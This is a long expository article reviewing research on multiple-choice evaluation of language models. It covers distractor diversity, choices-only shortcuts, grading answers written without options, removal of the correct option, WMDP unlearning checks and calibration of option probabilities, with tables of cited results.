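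The rescaling may be part of the reason. A model that gives four options 0.9990, 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002 also has an H of 0.94, even though the three distractors together received only 0.001 of the probability. Gemma gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.98 on CommonsenseQA, so its H often depends on the ratios between tiny probabilities. Song and Park therefore use H only to describe whole benchmarks. They find individual items worth checking with a different test, which replaces the distractors with city names.

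### What an even spread can mean

Wrong answers may spread evenly over the distractors because several good distractors catch different errors, because the examinees are guessing, or because the question is unclear.

Diener and colleagues' results show signs of guessing by students who knew too little mechanics to make the standard mistake consistently. They picked seven items that few students answered correctly and on which the wrong answers were concentrated, then divided each of two classes into higher and lower scorers. In 13 of the 14 comparisons, the lower scorers' wrong answers were more spread out. On one item, 25% of the wrong answers in the lower half of the smaller class matched the documented misconception, compared with 82% in the upper half.

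The item can also be the cause. The mechanics test's guide excludes seven items from the main score, some because they check reading and others because students can get them right for the wrong reasons. On the four of these that few students answered correctly, the effective number of distractors was between 0.50 and 0.84 of the number available, compared with between 0.21 and 0.40 on the seven items where wrong answers were concentrated.

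There would be better evidence that variety is useful if items with a wide spread of wrong answers also separated strong examinees from weak ones. Vij, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, found such a link in 691 items from a dentistry question bank. Distractor entropy correlated at 0.47 with the upper–lower index for the right answer, calculated from the top and bottom thirds of examinees. Much of this probably reflects difficulty, because an item that nearly everyone gets right has few wrong answers to spread out and little room to discriminate. After the researchers adjusted for difficulty and other features, the index rose by only about 0.016 for each standard deviation of entropy, compared with an average index of 0.166. The figures for individual items are also rough, because a typical item had 33 users and about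 six wrong responses.

### Separating variety from plausibility

These are all correlations. To find out how variety affects accuracy, an experimenter would have to change how varied the wrong options are without changing how plausible they are, which is difficult.

Raina and colleagues came closest with a language model. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite the distractors in the RACE++ test questions, then tested their reading-comprehension model on the new versions:

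| Request to ChatGPT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original distractors) | 85.0% |
| More plausible | 74.6% |
| Less plausible | 84.0% |
| More diverse | 74.6% |
| Less diverse | 62.0% |

If similar distractors are easy to rule out together, the less diverse ones should have raised accuracy, but they lowered it by 23 points. The requests probably also changed how plausible the distractors were. ChatGPT was given the correct answer, so it could have made the three distractors more alike by moving them all closer to that answer. Some may even have become correct. The change in diversity was also unreliable, since the "more diverse" set scored higher on diversity than the "less diverse" set for only 63% of questions, compared with about 50% by chance.

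Kang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Cloze Question Distractor Generation*, met the same problem when generating wrong answers for fill-in-the-blank questions. They took a model trained to fill the blank correctly and deleted the words of the passage that it relied on most, so that it produced wrong answers instead. As they raised the share of deleted words from 10% to 50%, the diversity of these answers rose from 0.655 to 0.673 and their plausibility fell from 0.340 to 0.292. Some of this trade-off comes from measuring plausibility as closeness in meaning to the right answer, because wrong answers that are all close to the right one can't be very far from each other.

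Experiments with people have the same problem. Atalmis and Kingston (2018), in *The Impact of Homogeneity of Answer Choices on Item Difficulty and Discrimination*, gave comparable groups of pupils 22 pairs of mathematics items. One item in each pair had similar options and the other had dissimilar options. The items with similar options tended to be easier, but not when the writers had used the same strategy to construct both sets of options. Discrimination did not change significantly. On a professional licensing examination, *The Effect of Option Homogeneity in Multiple-Choice Items* found no consistent effect on difficulty or discrimination. That study measured how similar the options were to the key, which can make them more tempting. It did not measure how similar the distractors were to each other, which can make them easier to dismiss together.

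No published experiment seems to change how varied the distractors are while holding their plausibility fixed. An experimenter could show models each distractor alone beside the key and record how often they choose it. The experimenter could then assemble sets of three distractors that models chose equally often, with some sets built on a single error and others on three different errors. Under the assumptions of the independence example, the single-error sets should give higher accuracy, by at most about 16 points. If accuracy were the same for both kinds of set, models would probably not be ruling out distractors the way the example assumes.

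## Can models find the right answer without seeing the question?

An examinee can sometimes pick the correct answer because the wrong options paraphrase one another, or because only one option has the right form. Testers can measure how often this happens by hiding the question. In a choices-only test, a language model sees only the lettered options and has to choose one. Its choices-only accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly. If the options contained no clues, this would be about 25% on four-option items.

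Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave this test to four open models on three benchmarks, after showing them 5 to 25 examples of option lists with the correct letter. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common correct letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 58.5%, about 33 points above that baseline.

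The researchers first checked whether the models had memorised the test. They kept the question but replaced all four options with the right answer, or left them blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. No model did much better than the baseline. These prompts can't rule out that the models remembered the text of the answer, because that would not have helped them pick the letter. The researchers then showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. On ARC and MMLU this worked less well than showing all four together, which suggests that the models were comparing the options.

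A model that favors one letter can appear to succeed at this task. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the questions, but only because it answered A on 92% of the items and A was correct on 29% of them. To test whether models were using the content of the options, Ovcharov moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say and picks each letter with a fixed probability, its accuracy when the correct answer is at A equals its probability of picking A, and likewise for the other letters, so the four accuracies add up to 1. On a sample of 400 items, the accuracies of Amazon's Nova Pro added up to 1.09, which is not clearly different from 1. Those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 added up to 2.01, an average accuracy of 50%, which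 letter preferences alone cannot produce.

### Training a model on the options alone

Training a model on many option lists and their correct answers gives a better idea of how much information the options contain than prompting does, because the trained model can learn which features of the options matter instead of having to guess. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and his co-workers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on each benchmark's training set or, where there was none, on half of the test set, and measured its accuracy on items it had not been trained on.

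| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its second version gives two options per question. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers had selected partly to remove questions that models can answer without seeing the question text. The trained model scored 87% on HellaSwag and even higher on GoldenSwag.

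Chandak's team describe their accuracies as a lower bound on the share of items that a model can solve without the question, because a better classifier might find more cues. But some of the right answers are lucky guesses, so the last column applies the standard correction for guessing. On MMLU, a model that found the right answer on 19% of the items and guessed blindly on the rest would also score 39%. The items probably don't divide so cleanly into solved and guessed, since the cues on some may rule out only one or two options.

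The trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four. A language model wrote the added wrong options, so they may differ in style from the original correct answer and make it easier to spot.

Without the training, the same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with the options alone. So the 41% measures the benchmark more than Qwen's ordinary behaviour. Neither figure measures what Qwen does when it can read the question.

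### What gives the answer away

The simplest cue is an option that stands apart from the others. In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* explains that a model could do much better than chance by avoiding them. The benchmark's creators replaced that version with the two-option version, in which no option can be the odd one out.

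Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, give an example from ARC in which the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. This was the right answer, although the question asked which option would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

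Length and style can also separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) reduced each answer in the two-option TruthfulQA to six numbers, including its word count, the number of negations and how much it hedges. From these numbers alone, a simple statistical classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% by chance. Negation helped most. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers begin with a negation, but only 6% of the false ones do. This is partly because the questions are about misconceptions, so the true answer is often "no", but a model can still use the pattern. In HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

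A model can also infer the question from the options. Without its stem, the strong version of the Burkina Faso item shows only the options Bobo-Dioulasso, Bamako, Ouagadougou and Niamey. Three of these cities are national capitals, so a model looking for the odd one out would choose Bobo-Dioulasso and be wrong. A model that knows more geography may notice that two of the cities are in Burkina Faso. A question about that country's capital would explain why the options also include its second city and the capitals of two neighbours. The model would then choose Ouagadougou, but only if it knew that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, which is what the item tests.

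Recent models often seem to infer the missing question from the answer options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read 180 pieces of reasoning that three models wrote while answering ARC items from the options alone. When a model guessed the question and then chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2's guesses matched in 42% of 43 comparable cases where it answered correctly. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but this was more common when the model was wrong. The written reasoning may not accurately describe how a model chose its answer, and the models may have been trained on some of the items.

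Sometimes a model can find the right answer without guessing the question. One of Ovcharov's items asks what a child under 14 may do independently under Ukrainian law. The correct answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "perform various everyday transactions". The civil code uses the first phrase, so anyone who knows the code can recognise it as real law without seeing the question. This would show legal knowledge, but not the ability to apply it to a question.

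### Do models rely on these cues when they can read the question?

High choices-only accuracy proves that a model can often pick the right answer from the options alone. The model may not need to do this when it can also read the question. Even if it answers an item correctly both with and without the question, it could be using a different method each time.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the question and picks the same option both times gets one question in each pair right, so it scores 50% however good it is at spotting cues in the options.

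They built 820 such questions from six collections of science and common-sense items and tested 12 models on them. A model whose rank on the original test depended on cues in the options should have ranked lower on the new questions, but none dropped far. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt.

This is good evidence that no model had ranked highly mainly by exploiting cues in the answer options. It is weaker evidence that the models didn't use cues at all, because a ranking stays the same if every model gains by a similar amount. A more direct test would count the pairs in which a model gets both questions right, since a model that ignores the stem can't do that consistently. The evidence is also limited to models from 2024 or earlier and to new questions with only two options each.

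In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to separate harmless from harmful cases of models answering correctly from the options alone. Their toolkit prompts GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer each item from its options and then guess the question. It counts the item as having a shortcut only if the models choose the correct answer and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. A language model compares the two questions, and it agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample of 271 items.

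In one of their examples, the answer options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might reason that the other three don't belong in ordinary recycling, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for the right reason. The toolkit would count only the first case as a shortcut.

On TruthfulQA, the three models found the correct answer without the question on 83% of the items, but the toolkit counted only 6% as shortcuts. (Chandak's team also reported 83%, but the match is a coincidence, since their figure comes from a small trained model and this one from large prompted models.) The difference shows how often the models could reconstruct the question, but not that they used the reconstruction to find the answer. TruthfulQA's options often restate the question, as in "No, water cannot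 be turned into wine", so a model could choose that option because it begins with "No" and still guess the question perfectly. The negation cue that Namjoo's team found may therefore be present in many of the items the toolkit cleared.

The toolkit can also report shortcuts that aren't there. When the options of a four-option item contain no cue and the models can't guess the question, the models will still pick the key about a quarter of the time, and the toolkit will then report a shortcut. On HellaSwag it reported shortcuts in 31% of items, not far above what luck could produce. It would also report a shortcut if a model recognised real law without guessing the question, as on the Ukrainian item.

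Scores on the complete questions give a little more evidence. If models relied on the shortcuts, they should do better on items that have them. Across all the items from 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 77% both on items with reported shortcuts and on the rest. On TruthfulQA, they averaged 60% on the shortcut items and 78% on the rest. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because an item whose question is hard to guess may also be unusual or badly written, and so harder to answer.

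### Removing the items that models can answer from their options

Whatever the explanation, a tester can drop the suspicious items and check whether the results change. When BenchMarker dropped the items with reported shortcuts, the ranking of its ten models stayed the same. Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs of answers from TruthfulQA until their six features barely separated true answers from false ones, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The rankings of 14 open models before and after the removal had a correlation of 0.915.

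Such cleaning may stop working as models improve. Ovcharov had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answer each of the 11,990 items eight times from the shuffled options alone, and dropped those it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored only 20.4% without the question, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. The stronger models evidently recognised more from the options than Haiku did.

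The models could have been remembering the items, which had been public since July 2024. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor from each item and asked the models to supply its wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini reproduced it almost exactly in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the items in training. But it found the right answer from the options alone no more often on those items than on the others.

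Haiku's 20.4% is below the 25% expected from guessing because Ovcharov dropped the items on which Haiku preferred the key, which left too many on which it prefers a distractor. Other models with similar preferences will also do worse on the remaining items, even if they know as much as before. A model that knows none of the answers can therefore score below 25% on a filtered test.

### Has a model lost hazardous knowledge?

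A few shortcuts may do little harm when testers only want to rank models, but they matter more when a developer wants to show that a model does not know something. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) contains multiple-choice questions related to dangerous biology and other hazards, and researchers use it to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Ideally, successful removal would lower the model's score on these four-option questions to 25%.

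O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the benchmark's biology part. A model with no knowledge of biology could therefore score far above chance, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the attempt to remove that knowledge had failed.

Dropping every item that models can answer from the options alone carries the opposite risk of discarding evidence that a model still has knowledge the developer tried to remove. One of the paper's examples asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct answer is the longest option, but it is also the only one that accurately describes the enzyme. A model may choose it without seeing the question because of its length or because it knows some virology.

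O'Brien and colleagues gave the options of all 1,273 biology items to three open models, which scored between 50% and 55%. All three found the key on 405 items, and the researchers set these aside as exploitable. They then tested models of 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text from which they had filtered documents about hazardous biology. These models saw the complete questions:

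| Training text | All 1,273 items | 405 items answerable from options | Other 868 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Much of the success on the 405 "exploitable" items seems to have depended on biological knowledge. The strong filter, which removed biology from the training text, lowered accuracy by 24 points on these items and by less than 9 points on the others. It should have made little difference if only length and style revealed the answers, because a model can choose the longest option without knowing any virology. A broad loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, since the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

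Accuracy on the 405 items also started higher. The strong filter removed about half of the accuracy above the 25% expected by chance in both groups, 50% on the 405 items and 47% on the rest. For this filter, dropping the 405 items changes the estimate of how much knowledge remains more than the estimate of what share was removed. The weak filter removed 34% of the above-chance accuracy on the 405 items and 51% on the rest, so including the 405 items makes it look less effective.

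Even with the strong filter, the model scored 49.1% on the 405 items. Some of that score could come from shortcuts, and some from general biology that the filter left in place. The researchers could separate the two by testing their filtered and unfiltered models on the answer options alone. If the filtered model picked the correct answer as often as the unfiltered one, the options would contain cues that reveal it without hazardous knowledge. If the filtered model did much worse, the items would belong in the test.

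The 868 remaining items also have Ovcharov's two problems. First, a stronger model may still be able to answer many of them from the options alone. Second, the researchers chose the items partly based on three models' mistakes, so a model with similar preferences and no relevant knowledge might score below 25%. The filtered models' scores of about 34% could therefore understate what they still know.

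## Do models that pick the right option know the answer without the options?

Hiding the question shows how much a model can get from the options alone. To see how much it knows without the options, a tester can show only the question and ask the model to write its answer. Written answers are harder to grade because a right answer can take many forms.

One solution is answer matching, in which a second language model sees the question and the key and decides whether the written answer means the same as the key. This model needs to know much less about the subject than a judge working without the key. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak et al.) compares the two kinds of grader on hard problems from MATH, a benchmark whose answers a program can check exactly. It measures each grader's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for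 perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with the key.

### Twelve models on medical questions

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) applied answer matching to 2,576 four-option questions from the American medical licensing examination, Indian entrance examinations and a question bank for doctors. Twelve models answered every question with and without the options, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the written answers with the key. Without the options, average accuracy fell by 31.3 points, from 82.3% to 50.9%.

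Some of that fall occurs because the models can no longer guess from the options. By the guessing equation, a model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest would score 63.2%, so blind guessing explains about 12 of the 31 points. Even if the models could rule out two options on every question they couldn't answer, they would score only 75.5%.

The table shows the multiple-choice scores of six of the models after the standard correction for guessing. The last column gives the estimated share of questions on which a model picks the correct option, and not by luck, but doesn't write the answer when it isn't shown the options.

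| Model | With options | Without options | Fall (points) | With options, corrected | Gap after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 86.4% | 20.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 81.5% | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 77.7% | 31.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 71.7% | 32.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.4% | 49.9% | 27.4 | 69.9% | 20.0 |
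| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 | 50.4% | 20.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 | 76.4% | 25.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 9 points more than GPT-5.6 Luna when the options were removed, but the two drops are the same after correction for guessing, because Llama had more questions to guess on. The same arithmetic applies to the paper's comparison of large and small models. The larger model from each of six developers led the smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 points without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are, which is true of the raw scores. Blind guessing among four options shrinks any difference in knowledge by a quarter, which would reduce a 13.4-point gap to 10.05. Apart from extra lucky guesses, the smaller models don't seem to get any more help from the options than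 the larger ones. The researchers also note that the gap does not widen when measured in odds instead of percentage points.

Guessing can't explain why some models changed rank when the options were removed. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, beat GPT-OSS 20B by 8.7 points with the options and trailed it by 1.4 points without them. The researchers suggest that models trained on medical data depend more on the options.

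Models may also do worse without options because they reason less. Without options, MedGemma 27B used only about 180 tokens per question, including the question itself, so it can have done little written reasoning. Qwen 3.5 9B averaged about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and 530 without them, so less reasoning may explain part of its large drop.

### Vague questions and strict grading

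A model can also give a wrong written answer even though it knows the subject. One of the Indian questions is "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Without the options, any true statement about that tooth is a reasonable reply, but the grader checks for a particular one.

Questions that become ambiguous without their options may be common in medical examinations. Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023), in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions*, removed the options from 100 items in the American licensing examination. Three physicians then dropped the items that had become ambiguous, which left 71. A typical dropped item asked for the best next step in diagnosis, but without the options it was no longer clear that the answer should be a laboratory test.

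Suppose that 29% of the questions in the 2026 study were equally unfair and that the models failed all of them. Their score of 50.9% would then mean that they answered 71.7% of the fair questions correctly. If they knew 71.7% of all the answers, guessing on the rest would give them 78.8% with the options, just 3.5 points below their actual score. This is an extreme case, since GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the right answer to 76.5% of the American licensing questions and so failed fewer than 29% of them in total. Still, vague questions could account for a good part of the 19 points that guessing leaves unexplained.

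Strict grading probably matters less. An independent veterinarian reviewed 50 of Claude's decisions and agreed with all 25 rejections. With a sample that small, up to about 11% of all rejections could still be wrong, and correcting that many would add roughly 5 points to the written scores.

Chandak's team removed vague questions before testing models without options. A language model first discarded the MMLU-Pro questions that depend on their options, leaving about 5,500 of 12,000. Two people then examined 800 of these and agreed that 493 were specific enough and had a single right answer. By that standard, only about 28% of the benchmark suits written answers, and the remaining questions lean towards science and mathematics. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 126 of 198 passed. The researchers report that models' scores on these still fell by over 20% without the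 options, and that the best model scored 60%. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score only 70% with the options, so neither luck nor vagueness seems to explain the whole drop.

### Which questions does the format get wrong?

Averages can hide disagreement about individual questions. Chandak's team gave Qwen2.5-7B the same MATH problems with and without answer options, and had a program grade the written answers. The two sets of grades agreed only weakly (Scott's π = 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer without the options.

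Guessing alone would not have lowered agreement nearly that far. The model's written accuracy was about 52%. If it had also picked the key on those problems and on a quarter of the others by luck, π would have been about 0.75. For π to be 0.26, the two sets of marks have to disagree on roughly a third of the problems. (Two written attempts under different prompts would disagree sometimes too, and their π would be a fairer standard than 1.)

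The researchers also showed the model each option separately and gave it credit only if it accepted the key and rejected every other option. Accuracy was about 50%, very close to the written score, but π was still only 0.43. This stricter format credited the model with many problems it had not answered correctly in writing.

On calculation questions, a model can compute a wrong value and still pick the right option. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes models that computed a badly wrong value and then chose the nearest option. Sometimes they wrote that their own result was not among the options. A tester who checks only the chosen letter will count this as a correct calculation.

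*LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long recordings, sorts the answers of five closed models by whether they succeeded in each format:

| | Written answer passes | Written answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the key | 21% | 19% |
| Picks a distractor | 6% | 15% |

The remaining 39% of written answers were partly right. When the written answer failed, the models had still picked the correct option 56% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. On one question about when something happened, all five models chose the right time from four options, but none could state it without the options.

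The 6% in the bottom row shows that options can also hide what a model knows. When asked to summarise a recording without options, all five models wrote the right answer, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options.

### Does recognition count?

A model that picks the right time from four candidates may have remembered roughly when the event happened, which is knowledge of the recording even if it isn't enough to name the minute. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) points out that written and multiple-choice questions both require retrieval from memory, and that the main difference is that written questions give fewer cues.

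People show a similar gap. Sher and colleagues found that students scored 0.86 standard deviations lower on short written answers than on multiple choice after one outlying group was excluded. With that group included, the difference was not statistically significant. Mee and colleagues randomly assigned medical students to the two formats and also found the written questions generally harder. The written questions separated strong students from weak ones slightly better, but the researchers considered the formats interchangeable unless it matters that the student produces the answer. Producing the answer does matter for a model that has to suggest a diagnosis from a patient's notes. Checking a diagnosis that a doctor has already made is closer to recognition.

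However, a model can score well on multiple-choice questions by recognising the right answer or by eliminating the wrong ones. The pooled lists of 20 options described earlier can help separate the two. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it in the longer list, whereas one that had only ruled out the original three distractors may choose something else. Eltahir and colleagues call the fall in accuracy with the longer list the "elimination credit". It was small for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest model, so weak distractors contributed little to its score. That score still measures recognition, since the right answer was always on the list.

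### Taking the right answer away

Testers can also remove the correct option to check whether a model is answering by elimination. Suppose the question about the capital of Burkina Faso offers Bobo-Dioulasso, Bamako, Niamey and "None of the other answers". A model that knows the capital is Ouagadougou should choose the last option. A model that had picked Ouagadougou because it seemed the least wrong may now pick Bobo-Dioulasso.

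Early results seemed to support the second description. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) found that only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose "None of the above" more than 48.5% of the time when it replaced the correct option. In *None of the Others* (2025), Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco ran a larger test on 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 unpublished university entrance questions, in English and Spanish. Every model lost between 10% and 92.5% of its original accuracy. On the English MMLU questions, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%.

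Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret large falls as a sign that a model had relied on memory instead of reasoning. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below the 25% it would have scored by choosing at random, so it must have been avoiding the phrase. They suggest this is because examinations often include such an option, but it is seldom the right one. A small relative fall can be misleading too. Llama 2 7B had one of the smallest on these questions, from 40% to 29%, because it started close to chance and could not fall much further before reaching it.

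Newer models do much better, though they still make this mistake. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told models to write "ABSTAIN" if no option was valid. GPT-5 had answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly and abstained on 88.4% of the altered ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 96.7% and 79.3%. When the correct option was removed from questions that a model had always answered correctly, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and the much weaker GPT-4.1 nano on 45.5%.

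### The least bad option or an unpopular phrase?

If models were merely avoiding the phrase, they would choose it equally rarely whether or not the key was there. Eltahir and colleagues tested both situations. They printed "none of these" on every item and removed the right answer from two items in five:

| Model | Chose "none" when the key was missing | Chose "none" when the key was present |
|---|---|---|
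| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.8% | 10.9% |

All of these models could detect to some extent that the answer was missing. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found the same pattern in questions about pictures. The first column of the table is misleading by itself. Qwen2.5-7B seems better than Qwen3-32B at detecting a missing answer, but it also chose "none" far more often when the answer was there. Models also do not always avoid the phrase "None of the above". In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4% when it was a wrong option, and to 35.0% when it was the right one.

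How often a model picks a wrong option depends heavily on the instructions. On mathematics questions it had reliably solved, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers. This fell to 9.1% when the prompt also explained that there might be no valid option. The model's mastery of the questions was the same in both cases, so many of its wrong picks under the first prompt reflect how it understood the task.

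A model that has worked out the right answer but can't find it among the options may treat the omission as a misprint and choose the closest one. Kim and Jung's scoring makes that sensible. A right answer gains 4 points, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining gains none, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. Changing the penalty to 0.5 or 2 points moves this threshold to 11% or 33% but hardly changed the share of wrong picks, so the models do not seem to have based their choices on this calculation.

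On some questions, the examiner wants the least bad option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* gives the example of a medical question about which cannula size to use. If the tester removes the right size, the next one in the sequence becomes the logical choice, so picking it does not show that the model didn't know the right size. This may be partly why GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved in a set of mixed subjects, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. The two sets also differ in difficulty and number of options.

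*When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), a study of questions about videos, offers some evidence for the least-bad reading that doesn't depend on how often models choose "None of the above". After the key was removed, models were almost as confident in a distractor as they had been in their original choice. If they had recognised the key as the only right answer, their confidence should have dropped. They also gave "None of the above" almost no probability, as the avoidance reading predicts, so both explanations may be true of the same model.

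Correctly choosing "none" doesn't prove that a model knows the answer either. *RealFin* (2026), which tested models on finance questions, found that some models chose "none" but gave explanations that didn't support the choice. A more informative test would start with questions that a model answers correctly without seeing any options. The tester would then remove the correct option from half of them and record how often the model chooses "none" in each half. A wrong choice couldn't then be explained by the model never having known the answer.

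## How do wrong options affect a model's confidence?

When a tester removes the right option, a model can stay almost as confident in a wrong option as it was in its first choice. This is partly because testers usually measure confidence by rescaling the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one. Each figure then only compares an option with the others on the list, so an unlikely answer can score high if the other options are even less likely.

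Suppose a model is unsure which city is the third largest in Burkina Faso. It gives a 30% chance to Banfora, a 10% chance to Koudougou, which is correct, and small chances to many other towns. Two testers write different distractors for the same question:

| | Koudougou (key) | First distractor | Second | Third | Total | Koudougou's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak list | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 77% |
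| Strong list | 0.10 | 0.30 (Banfora) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 24% |

The model's belief in Koudougou is 10% with both lists, but it appears 77% sure of Koudougou with the weak list and 24% sure with the strong list, where it would choose Banfora.

The 77% is correct as the probability that Koudougou is right, given that one of the four listed options is. It is a poor predictor of how the model would do without the list, when the model would answer Banfora.

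Adding weak options changes the figure too. With nine distractors at 1% each, the model would appear 53% sure. *Self-Ensemble* splits a long list of options into groups and combines the model's predictions across them. It is based on the observation that, with many options, models are underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because even if a perfectly calibrated model is 70% sure of every answer, its confidence is 30 points too low on the answers it gets right and 70 points too high on the ones it gets wrong.

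Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that Anthropic's larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities when they were shown lettered options. The researchers noted that a model needs only the relative weights of the options to do this. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", the models also had to judge how likely the listed answers were in absolute terms. In the weak list above, a consistent model would give that option 88%. Accuracy and calibration became much worse, and even the largest model (52 billion parameters) chose "none of the above" too rarely.

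The spread of probability over the options is also an unreliable measure of how tempting the distractors are. *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) measures this spread with the entropy of the rescaled probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1.39 for four options, and treats higher entropy as a sign of more plausible distractors. But the strong list has slightly lower entropy than the weak list (0.76 versus 0.79), because the model gives a fairly high probability to one tempting wrong answer, Banfora.

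Training can change a model's option probabilities without changing which option it prefers. Kadavath's team also tested a version of their model trained further on people's preferences between replies. Its probabilities were far too extreme, but raising each one to the power 1/2.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 largely fixed the problem on three tests. The same adjustment turns probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.68, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11. A high option probability can therefore reflect implausible wrong options or training that makes probabilities more extreme, as well as knowledge.

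### When the options include the right answer

Showing a model a list of options can improve its calibration a great deal, even when the model states its confidence as a number. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models with and without options on three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the distractors. The most striking result for its larger relative GPT-4o came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models:

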